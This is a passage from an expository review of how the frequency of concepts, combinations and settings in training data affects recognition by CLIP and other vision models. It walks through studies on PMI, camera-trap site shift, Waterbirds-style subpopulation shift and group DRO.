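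The same problem occurs in image generation. When Parashar and colleagues asked SD-XL for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, it drew an apple with thorns. When they used the plant's other name, "datura", it drew the right flower, so it had evidently learned what the flower looks like, but under a different name.

Naming explains only part of the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. Across the nine tests Parashar and colleagues used for this comparison, switching to frequent synonyms raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on the rarest 20% of classes and by 2.1 points on the rest, which narrowed the gap from 13.2 points to 10.9. On ImageNet the gap barely changed, from 9.6 points to 9.2. Most of the gap therefore has some other cause, or comes from names that have no better synonym.

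Naming and frequency may not be rival explanations, because REAL-Prompt selects names by their frequency in captions. Its success suggests that frequency matters for words as well as for pictures. However, frequent synonyms might also work better for other reasons, such as being less ambiguous, and the experiment did not separate these possibilities.

### Why CLIP favours frequent classes less than supervised networks do

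Wen and colleagues found that CLIP models also had little tendency to *choose* frequent classes more often than rare ones. Supervised networks do this much more. The longer weight vectors of frequent classes cannot fully explain this bias, because supervised networks still favoured frequent classes when Wen and colleagues gave every weight vector the same length in controlled experiments.

They traced much of the remaining difference to the number of classes compared at each training step. A supervised network normally scores every class for every picture, while contrastive training compares each picture only with the captions in the batch. On ImageNet-Captions, which pairs about 450,000 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. The share would be far smaller for a web dataset with many thousands of concepts.

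An example shows why this could protect rare classes. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures, ten of which show night snakes, and each batch holds 1,000. In one pass through the data, a supervised network raises the score for "night snake" on ten pictures and lowers it on the other 999,990. In contrastive training, captions about night snakes appear in only about ten batches, so their similarity is lowered for only about 9,990 other pictures. A concept with 100,000 pictures appears in practically every batch, so its captions' similarity is lowered for nearly all the other pictures. These counts do not measure the bias itself, because the reductions differ in size, but they show that contrastive training limits the reductions far more for rare concepts than for frequent ones.

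To test the explanation, Wen and colleagues trained supervised networks on ImageNet-Captions with a shorter list of candidate classes at each step. The list contained the classes in the current batch, and any remaining places went to classes drawn at random in proportion to their frequency. Shorter lists reduced the networks' tendency to choose frequent classes, and a list of about 100 classes worked best when accuracy was considered too. With that list, accuracy correlated with class frequency about as weakly as in a CLIP model trained on captions made from class names.

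CLIP models trained on the real Flickr text did better still. As Wen and colleagues included more of the original title, description and tags, accuracy rose and depended less on class frequency. Larger datasets had a similar effect, as did adding pictures of concepts outside the test.

These experiments are good evidence that how much rarity hurts recognition depends on how a model learns. The supervised network with a long candidate list and the one with a short list trained on the same pictures, so the number of examples per class cannot explain why one favoured frequent classes more than the other.

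### Changing one concept's count

The most direct way to test whether rarity causes a failure is to change how many training pairs show a concept and keep everything else the same. Researchers could take a concept with 10,000 matched pairs and train four models, each on a dataset that keeps 10, 100, 1,000 or all 10,000 of those pairs. They would replace the removed pairs with unrelated ones to keep the dataset the same size, and test all four models with the same pictures and prompts. Any consistent difference in accuracy on the concept, beyond the chance variation between repeated training runs, would then come from the number of matched pairs.

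Training four large models for every concept would be very expensive, but one set of models could test many concepts at once. With 400 concepts, researchers could randomly assign 100 to each of the four counts. The groups would then be about equally hard on average, so rarity would no longer be linked to difficulty. If accuracy varied as much among these concepts as it did among the 29 classes in YFCC-15M, each group's average accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points. If accuracy rose by 7 points with each tenfold increase in pairs, the difference would be hard to detect between neighbouring groups but clear between the groups with 10 and 10,000 pairs, which would differ by 21 points.

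Training three more models, with the counts rotated among the groups, would test every concept at every count and show whether accuracy on individual concepts rises steadily or follows an S-shaped curve. The researchers could also keep all the pictures and delete the concept's name from the captions. If accuracy fell as much as when they removed the image-caption pairs altogether, the model would mainly be missing the link between the name and the appearance.

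The design is limited to concepts that start with thousands of pairs, so it would show what happens when common concepts become rare, and naturally rare ones might behave differently. The pictures of related concepts would also have to stay constant, because removing most garter snake pictures from the training data might make a model worse at recognizing night snakes too.

Wen and colleagues did a simpler version of this experiment. They cut each tail class of ImageNet-Captions to one picture or none and trained new models. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on these classes. Because they set the counts, this is more direct evidence than a correlation. But they tested only counts of zero and one, and the classes they cut were already rare, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency.

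The failure could be partly reversed without adding pictures of the trimmed classes. When Wen and colleagues used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and kept it fixed, the new model did much better on those classes, including the ones with no training pictures. The encoder already placed the names of similar things near one another, so the model could use what it had learned from pictures of related classes to recognize an unfamiliar one. A supervised network given the same text embeddings as fixed weight vectors improved only slightly until Wen and colleagues also shortened its list of candidate classes.

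Two other kinds of experiment come close to the ideal design. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* changes the test pictures and leaves the training counts as they were. Liang and colleagues changed the training data, but their sampling altered the frequencies of many concepts at once.

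## Common objects in rare combinations and settings

The number of training images of a class cannot predict which photographs of that class a model will get wrong. Some of these errors may depend on what else is in the picture, so researchers also count how often concepts appear together in the training data.

The *co-occurrence frequency* of two concepts is the number of training examples in which both appear. It tends to be low whenever either concept is rare, so it cannot separate rare combinations from rare concepts. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two concepts occur together with how often they would by chance:

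PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that mention a, and p(a, b) is the share that mention both. Suppose two concepts each appear in 1% of captions and appear together in 0.001%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01%, so the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. The first row of this table shows this pair in a collection of 400 million captions, and the other rows show two more invented pairs.

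| Captions with each concept | Expected together by chance | Actually together | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 40,000 | 4,000 | −2.3 |
| 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 40 | 6.9 |

The third pair has the lowest co-occurrence frequency but the highest PMI, because its concepts are so rare that they would almost never appear together by chance. The first pair has a negative PMI even though 4,000 captions mention both concepts.

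### Familiar objects in unusual company

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie tested whether PMI predicts CLIP's accuracy. They chose 200,000 pairs of words from the LAION-400M vocabulary, including pairs that never share a caption. One word in each pair named an ImageNet class and the other named something else a picture could show. A language model wrote a one-sentence scene for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet class.

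The model correctly labelled a banana in a breakfast scene. It mislabelled a chambered nautilus on a corral fence as "night snake", and a music speaker with butter melting over it as "joystick". The table gives the results for these pictures and for the later tests. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the 5% of examples with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

| Test | Correlation with PMI | Gap in points |
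|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures, PMI of the chosen pair | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP, generated pictures, average PMI of all pairs in the description | 0.99 | 18 |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA, questions about text in pictures | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 |

The 14-point gap is a relative difference of 30%, so accuracy was roughly 47% at the top of the PMI range and 33% at the bottom. The 0.97 correlation must be between averages over many pictures, like the earlier correlations for binned concepts. If accuracy rises steadily with PMI, a gap of this size implies a correlation below 0.1 across individual pictures.

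The PMI values printed beside the example pictures range from about −24 to −16, far below those in the invented table. The published formulas divide the counts by the numbers of distinct words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. With 400 million captions, this lowers every value by about 19 and leaves the correlations unchanged. On the usual scale, "muffin" and "rifle" have a PMI of about −3.9, so they appear together about a fiftieth as often as chance would predict. "Breakfast" and "banana" have a PMI of about 1.2.

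One objection is that the image generator may draw objects badly when they appear in unusual combinations, as generators sometimes do with rare concepts. Qu and Xie acknowledge this, and their second test largely avoids the problem. They pasted a small generated object, at most 10% of the picture's size, at a random position in real ImageNet photographs, so the original object was equally realistic whatever was pasted. The gap shrank to 10 points, but this result is better evidence than the first test that the combination itself matters.

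Larger models helped very little. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on generated pictures was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited in the same way. But on the generated pictures, it weakened the relation no more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs did. The model may have just learned to ignore small pasted objects.

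The effect also appears in LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process pictures and answers questions about them in text. Here, Qu and Xie averaged PMI over the words in each question and its correct answer. The results in the table are for a version they built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The public version uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, but PMI calculated from LAION-400M still predicted its accuracy, with gaps of 10 points on questions about text and 13 on open-ended questions.

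LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, but they measured it only on questions whose correct answer was "yes". On those questions, a model that recognises familiar combinations better would also say "yes" more often when the PMI was high.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, judged from construction photographs whether workers were in danger from excavators. Every photograph contained both a worker and an excavator. The model flagged 65 of 70 dangerous scenes, but also 62 of 70 safe ones. It may have been treating the presence of both objects as a sign of danger, although a general tendency to give warnings would produce similar results. The test also includes no counts from the training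 data.

### Retrieving combinations absent from training

A second study from 2025, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested CLIP's retrieval on two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. They called a combination new if each of its objects appeared in at least one training pair but, by the matched count, no pair contained all of them.

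By this definition, 17 to 44% of searches that started from a caption involved new combinations, depending on the training dataset. The correct photograph was in the top ten results almost as often for these as for combinations that occurred in training. Searches that started from a photograph did slightly worse on new combinations, but still did well.

Wiedemer and colleagues found that the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success on both new and known combinations:

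average frequency = (f(1) × f(2) × … × f(n))^(1/n)

where f(i) is the number of training pairs that contain object i, and n is the number of objects. They chose this mean because a simple search engine could look for one object first and then search those results for the next. Its chance of success would be the product of its chances on the individual objects.

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so a tenfold increase in an object's frequency has the same predicted effect whichever object it is. It takes far fewer extra pairs to produce that increase for a rare object, which is why Wiedemer and colleagues call the rarest objects the bottleneck and recommend balancing how often objects appear in training.

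### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies appear to disagree about whether a rare combination makes common objects harder to recognise. But they tested different things.

| | Qu and Xie | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one object among 1,000 classes | Find a matching picture or caption |
| Success | Correct class ranked first | Correct item in the top ten |
| Pictures | Generated, or photographs with pasted objects | Unaltered photographs |
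| Rare combination | Two words with a low PMI | All the objects never together in one training pair |

A retrieval test can hide a model's failure to recognise one of the objects. If a caption mentions a giraffe and an umbrella, and only a few of the photographs show giraffes, the model can rank the right photograph in its top ten without recognising the umbrella. In the classification test, a model fails if it recognises the breakfast but not the banana.

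Many of the generated pictures are also stranger than the Flickr and COCO photographs. They show things like a muffin balanced on a rifle, while the photographs show scenes that people actually came across.

The rule for new combinations widens the difference, because a combination can count as new even when each of its objects often appears with each of the others in the training data. Suppose five objects each appear in 1% of 400 million training pairs. If they occurred independently, any two of them would appear together in about 40,000 training pairs, but the expected number containing all five would be only 0.04. A photograph of all five would probably count as a new combination. Photographs usually contain many objects, and 89 to 98% of the searches that started from a photograph counted as new. The tagger and the captions also miss objects, so some of these combinations were probably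 in the training data.

Captions that mention more objects are more likely to count as new, but they also give the model more objects to search for, which could offset a penalty for unfamiliar combinations. The results are therefore compatible, because CLIP can often retrieve a scene from its separate parts and still name an object less reliably when it appears with objects that rarely accompany it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to include the frequencies of both the parts and the combination in one analysis.

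Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, counted verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs such as "cut onion" in the data used to train EgoVLPv2, a model that matches videos with text. Searches for kitchen videos of pairs that occurred in training had a mean average precision of 24.3. For pairs whose verb and noun had occurred only separately, it was 14.9, no better than the 15.0 for actions with a verb or noun that never occurred.

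Among the pairs that did occur, pair frequency predicted the results even after Guo and Wray accounted for how common the verb and the noun were. A tenfold increase in pair frequency was associated with an increase in mean average precision of 7.0 points in searches for videos and 3.1 points in searches for captions. But the frequencies of the pair, verb and noun together explained at most 20% of the variation between pairs. Some of the relation may also come from the test, because a common action probably has more matching videos in it, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

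Guo and Wray also gave the model videos with two descriptions each, one correct and one with a single word replaced, such as "cut tomato" or "wash onion" for "cut onion". With more frequent pairs, the model preferred the correct noun more strongly but the correct verb slightly less strongly. Higher frequency therefore improved retrieval without consistently improving how well the model matched actions to objects.

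### Which new combinations are easy

Some properties look much the same wherever they appear. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of colour. Black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, so a model can often handle a rare pairing of colour and object by combining two frequent concepts. This does not work for the word "before", because a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

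The easy case has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model's embedding of a coloured shape is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. Then

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

A model that has embedded the three combinations on the right can calculate the embedding of the fourth. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that if embeddings add up exactly like this and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to classify all the others.

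They then trained networks from scratch on simple artificial pictures to find out when such embeddings develop. They controlled which combinations of two properties, such as colour and shape, appeared in training, and tested the networks on the remaining combinations.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the other combinations |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | About 60 to 80% |
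| Over 75% | Over 90% on most datasets |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best version of each network.

Adding more pictures of the same combinations helped much less. With four times as many pictures, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. But that test used an extreme case, in which each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object is a square and every square is red, more pictures like these cannot establish whether the label "red" refers to color or shape.

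Large pretrained models fall between these extremes. When Uselis and colleagues assumed that a combination's embedding is the sum of its parts' embeddings and used only two combinations per value, CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions, did best on shape. The better of the two exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset, but neither did so on all of them. CLIP's embeddings of combinations are partly, but not entirely, sums of their parts, which may be why low PMI hurts it only moderately.

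### Animals at new camera sites

In principle, researchers can measure the frequency of a setting like that of any other concept, by counting the training pictures that show an object against a certain background or from a certain angle. But captions seldom mention the background or angle, so researchers usually control the setting themselves.

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, built a dataset of more than 7 million pictures in which they varied pose, position, background, lighting and size. They also controlled how many of the training objects appeared with such variation. Models became robust only when a large share of the training objects varied. When only some classes varied, the benefit extended only to very similar classes. An object may therefore need to appear in varied settings itself, even if the training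 data show many other things in those settings.

Camera traps provide a natural version of this experiment because each camera repeatedly photographs the same place. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. The mix of species was similar in the two tests.

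| Input | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras as at familiar ones. Beery and colleagues also fitted lines to show how error fell as a species had more training pictures. On these lines, 500 pictures gave the same error at familiar cameras as 10,000 did at new ones. This twentyfold difference is a rough estimate, because the lines explained on average just 26% of the variation between species.

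Adding more pictures from the same places did little to close this gap. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures from each training camera to 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would help.

Later studies have found drops of very different sizes. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian parks in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a model that reached 90% across 227 separate camera stations in Gabon.

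Fergus also adapted DeepFaune, an open model trained on European wildlife, to British species and tested it on pictures contributed by volunteers. As in the earlier experiment, more of the same kind of picture did little to improve accuracy in new places. Training on 4,270 pictures gave about the same accuracy as training on all 42,719. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.6% without any new British pictures.

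Average accuracy can also hide large differences between sites. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, an image-text model for living things, at 546 camera sites without training it on pictures from those sites. For each site, the model chose from a list of the species expected there. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was only 50 to 80% at another 162. The model's confidence poorly predicted which sites would have low accuracy.

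Fine-tuning a model on pictures from the site where it will be used can make it less accurate. At 20 of these sites, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on all the pictures collected so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Average accuracy was 53.2% with fine-tuning and 75.8% without it. The backgrounds and the mix of animals changed over time, and some species had hardly any pictures to learn from. A method that corrected for uneven class frequencies and changed fewer of the model's parameters raised accuracy to 82.2%.

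### Household objects from unusual angles

Photos usually show objects upright, from the front and in expected places. To test models on less typical views, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects at home for the *ObjectNet* dataset. An app randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and the camera position. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet.

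On the overlapping classes, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet itself. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, attributes part of that drop to the classifiers having to label whole cluttered scenes, which often contained several objects. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that classifying the object on its own removed much of the drop. The improvement could have come from removing the unusual background, the other objects, or both.

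Barbu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each kind of variation by ranking the rooms, rotations and viewpoints for each class from highest to lowest accuracy, then averaging the rankings over classes. The best and worst differed by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

These figures exaggerate the effects, because some room will score highest by luck in every class. Each room had about 40 pictures per class. With accuracy around 30%, chance alone would separate the best of four rooms from the worst by more than 10 points, so the ranking is weak evidence that the room mattered.

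*Objaverse* (2022) isolates viewpoint better by showing 3D models of objects at 12 random orientations on a plain background. An image recognition model's accuracy on a random view was far lower than the share of objects it recognised from at least one of the 12 views. This comparison also favours the best view, since the model gets 12 attempts at each object, but the background cannot explain the difference.

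None of these tests measured how often each view appeared in training, but Barbu and colleagues added a known number of unusual views by retraining the final layer of an ImageNet classifier on some of the ObjectNet pictures. They then tested it on others. On the overlapping classes, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. Between eight and 64 pictures, the gain was about 12 points per tenfold increase in pictures. Some of the gain probably came from adjusting to phone photographs of homes in general rather than from learning the unusual angles.

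## Shifts between subpopulations, and the benchmarks that test them

A *subpopulation shift* is a change between training and use in the proportions of the subpopulations, or groups, in the data. For example, a park might train a classifier mostly on daytime pictures and then use it mostly at night. Such a shift can cause errors even when every setting appeared in the training data. The term also covers cases where a group had no training pictures.

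Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe both collections as mixtures of the same groups:

training data = α(1)P(1) + α(2)P(2) + …

data in use = β(1)P(1) + β(2)P(2) + …

P(g) is the distribution of pictures within group g. The numbers α(g) and β(g) are the group's shares, or *mixture weights*, and each set of weights adds up to 1 across the groups. Only the weights change, so overall accuracy in use is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their new shares.

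Suppose a classifier scores 97% on one group and 60% on another. If the first group supplies 95% of the pictures, average accuracy is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60 = 95.15%. With equal shares, the average falls to 78.5%, and if only the second group remains, it falls to 60%. Worst-group accuracy, here 60%, is the lowest average that a change in shares can produce, provided that the pictures within each group stay the same.

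### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues treat a picture as a combination of core features, such as a bird's bill and feet, and attributes, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class y into three factors:

P(y | picture) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(attributes | y, core) / P(attributes | core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and in use. The second and third depend on the make-up of the training data and can mislead a model when that make-up changes. This gives four basic types of shift, and training frequency means something different in each.

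| Type | Example | Frequency that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land | Pictures of each class with each background, compared with what chance would give |
| Attribute imbalance | Cats and dogs both seldom appear in snow | Pictures within each class that have the attribute |
| Class imbalance | Garter snakes are common and night snakes are rare | Pictures of the class, which is concept frequency |
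| Attribute generalisation | The training snakes are night snakes and garter snakes, and the test snakes are boa constrictors | Zero for the attribute in the test |

The first two types are easy to confuse. In a spurious correlation, the background helps the model guess the class during training, so the model learns to rely on it. In the other, snow might be equally rare in pictures of cats and dogs, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart, but the model still has few snowy pictures to learn from. Real datasets often combine several types.

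### How Waterbirds and MetaShift make groups rare

Waterbirds is the most widely used test of spurious correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of forests, oceans or lakes. In the training set, 95% of birds of each kind have the matching background. The counts below follow from this split and the sizes of the largest and smallest groups.

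| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and a land background is about 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, so the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are 62 to 1. If a bird's bill and feet favour "waterbird" by 20 to 1, a classifier that uses these odds will label it "landbird", and on data like the training set that label will usually be right. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background is no longer evidence and "waterbird" is the better label.

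A standard network reached 100% accuracy on every group of training pictures. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% when each group was weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It had learned the labels of all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise such birds reliably in new pictures.

Wrong labels account for some of the errors. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Correcting the labels raised the worst-group accuracy of one robust training method from 90.6% to 94.1%.

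Pasted birds can look artificial, so Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, used ordinary photographs. They started with Visual Genome, a collection of about 113,000 pictures with labeled objects. For every class, they made a subset for each accompanying object or general setting, such as "cat with sink", and discarded very small subsets. This left 12,868 subsets across 410 classes. They also measured the distance between subsets, based on how many pictures they share.

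In one experiment, Liang and Zou trained networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. They kept the training set at 1,700 pictures and varied the combined share of the two minority groups, outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The test set had equal numbers from all four groups.

| Minority share | Minority pictures | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
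|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% |

Each group had only about 144 test pictures, so the small difference between the first two rows could be chance. The drop at 1% is much larger. It might have been larger still under truly ordinary training, because the software Liang and Zou used repeats pictures from minority groups more often.

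### Groups with no training pictures

NICO++ covers more classes and settings, and the version that Yang and colleagues used has no training pictures for some of them. To build the dataset, Zhang, He and colleagues (*NICO++*, 2022) chose 80 classes and ten settings shared by all of them, such as grass and water. They added ten settings specific to each class, which could be a colour, an action, a camera angle or an accompanying object. They ran more than 32,000 web searches for phrases like "dog sitting on grass", downloaded over a million pictures, and kept the 232,400 that two annotators both accepted.

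Most combinations of a class and a shared setting have at least 200 pictures, so the full collection is fairly even. Yang and colleagues used 60 of the classes and six settings, which makes 360 groups, with 62,657 training pictures in total. The largest group had 811 training pictures and the smallest had none.

Worst-group accuracy is unreliable with so many groups, because the lowest of 360 scores is likely to be low partly by chance. Ordinary training scored 35.0%, and two other methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three of their runs, which suggests that the worst group also had only a few test pictures.

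In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested networks on subpopulations that were absent from training. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, using a hierarchy they had revised so that members of a group look alike, and randomly divided the original classes within each group between training and testing. In Living-17, which has 17 broad classes of animals, a network learns "snake" from night snakes and garter snakes and is tested on sea snakes and boa constrictors. It learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is tested on polar bears and brown bears.

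The table shows the results for ResNet-50. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the final layer, using training pictures of the new subclasses.

| Test | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

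Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on subclasses missing from training. Retraining the final layer recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in every test. The embeddings therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise the new subclasses, but the network had not learned which broad class each one belonged to.

People found the change much easier. Annotators saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed groups, then sorted 12 new pictures between them. Their accuracy fell only slightly on new subclasses, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network did better than people on familiar subclasses and worse on new ones. Because the groups were unnamed, annotators couldn't just rely on what they knew about snakes. But most adults have seen pictures of boa constrictors and polar bears, so the comparison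 overstates how well people generalise from 20 pictures.

### Reweighting and group robust optimisation

If the training pictures have group labels, the simplest remedy for a rare group is *reweighting*. Each picture gets a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so every group has the same total influence. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing pictures from all groups equally often.

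Equal influence does not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) therefore bases the weights on the model's current errors. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all pictures, while group DRO minimises the average penalty on whichever group has the highest. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed, training works as follows:

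1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a picture from one group and calculate the network's penalty on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × penalty), where η is a small positive number.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the penalty on the picture, in proportion to the group's weight.
6. Repeat from step 2 with another picture.

Suppose there are two groups with penalties of 0.1 and 2.3, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, their weights are 44.5% and 55.5%. If the penalties stayed the same, the weights would be 10% and 90% after ten updates each. In practice, the network improves on the second group, so that group's penalty falls and the weights stop moving apart.

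Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task is to distinguish blond hair from dark. CelebA's smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
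| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Reweighting achieved most of the improvement but slightly lowered average accuracy. It is less dependable on other tasks. On a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, its accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower than ordinary training's, while group DRO's was 11 points higher.

Group DRO also fails if the network fits its training pictures perfectly. The penalty for errors is then close to zero for every group, so changing the groups' weights has almost no effect. In this situation, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA. When a strong penalty on large network parameters prevented the perfect fit, group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training scored 37.8%.

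Models still tend to do worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's penalty, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by experiment. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,498. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

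### Which methods help with which shift

Sagawa and colleagues had group labels for every training picture, which is unusual outside benchmarks. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They reported their main results for the harder case without group labels, where methods that normally balance groups had to balance classes instead.

They also tested balancing the data only while the network learned its embeddings, or only while it learned its final layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training, with each dataset assigned to its main type of shift.

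| Main type of shift | Balanced embeddings | Balanced final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, the embeddings were good enough and the problem was in the final layer, much as Kang and colleagues had found for rare classes. For attribute imbalance, balancing the final layer did not help, but better embeddings helped a little. Neither change helped with attributes missing from training, which is unsurprising because there were no examples of them to reweight. Retraining the final layer did help with missing subclasses in BREEDS, but only because Santurkar and colleagues included pictures of those subclasses in the retraining data.

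The scores on individual datasets fit this pattern. On Waterbirds, the best method, DFR, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living-17, the best of the 20 methods reached only 33.1%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary training. The Waterbirds result may be inflated because DFR retrains the final layer on held-out data. The held-out birds appear equally often on both backgrounds, so DFR could benefit from balanced groups without any group labels.

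Pretraining networks on larger and more varied image collections also consistently improved worst-group accuracy. A group that is rare in the final training set may be better represented in the pretraining data.

### Choosing a model, and what its score leaves out

Researchers train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on a separate *validation set*. If they judge by overall accuracy, they may keep a version that does poorly on a small group. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared different selection rules with always choosing the version that had the highest accuracy on its worst group. Selecting by overall accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while selecting by accuracy on the worst *class*, which needs no group labels, reduced it by only 1.8.

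The simple rule was less successful on CelebA, where it lost 5.0 points. It can detect that a model does badly on blond people, but not that the failures are mainly on blond men. Group labels for the training pictures can also make a large difference. Group DRO scored 73.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds without them in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% with them.

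Some methods need group labels only for the validation set, which is much smaller than the training set. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that divides the training pictures into two halves according to how clearly the network separates each picture from the wrong class. It trains the network to work equally well on both halves, then uses the labelled validation set to refit the final layer and choose a version of the network. The method's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same labels.

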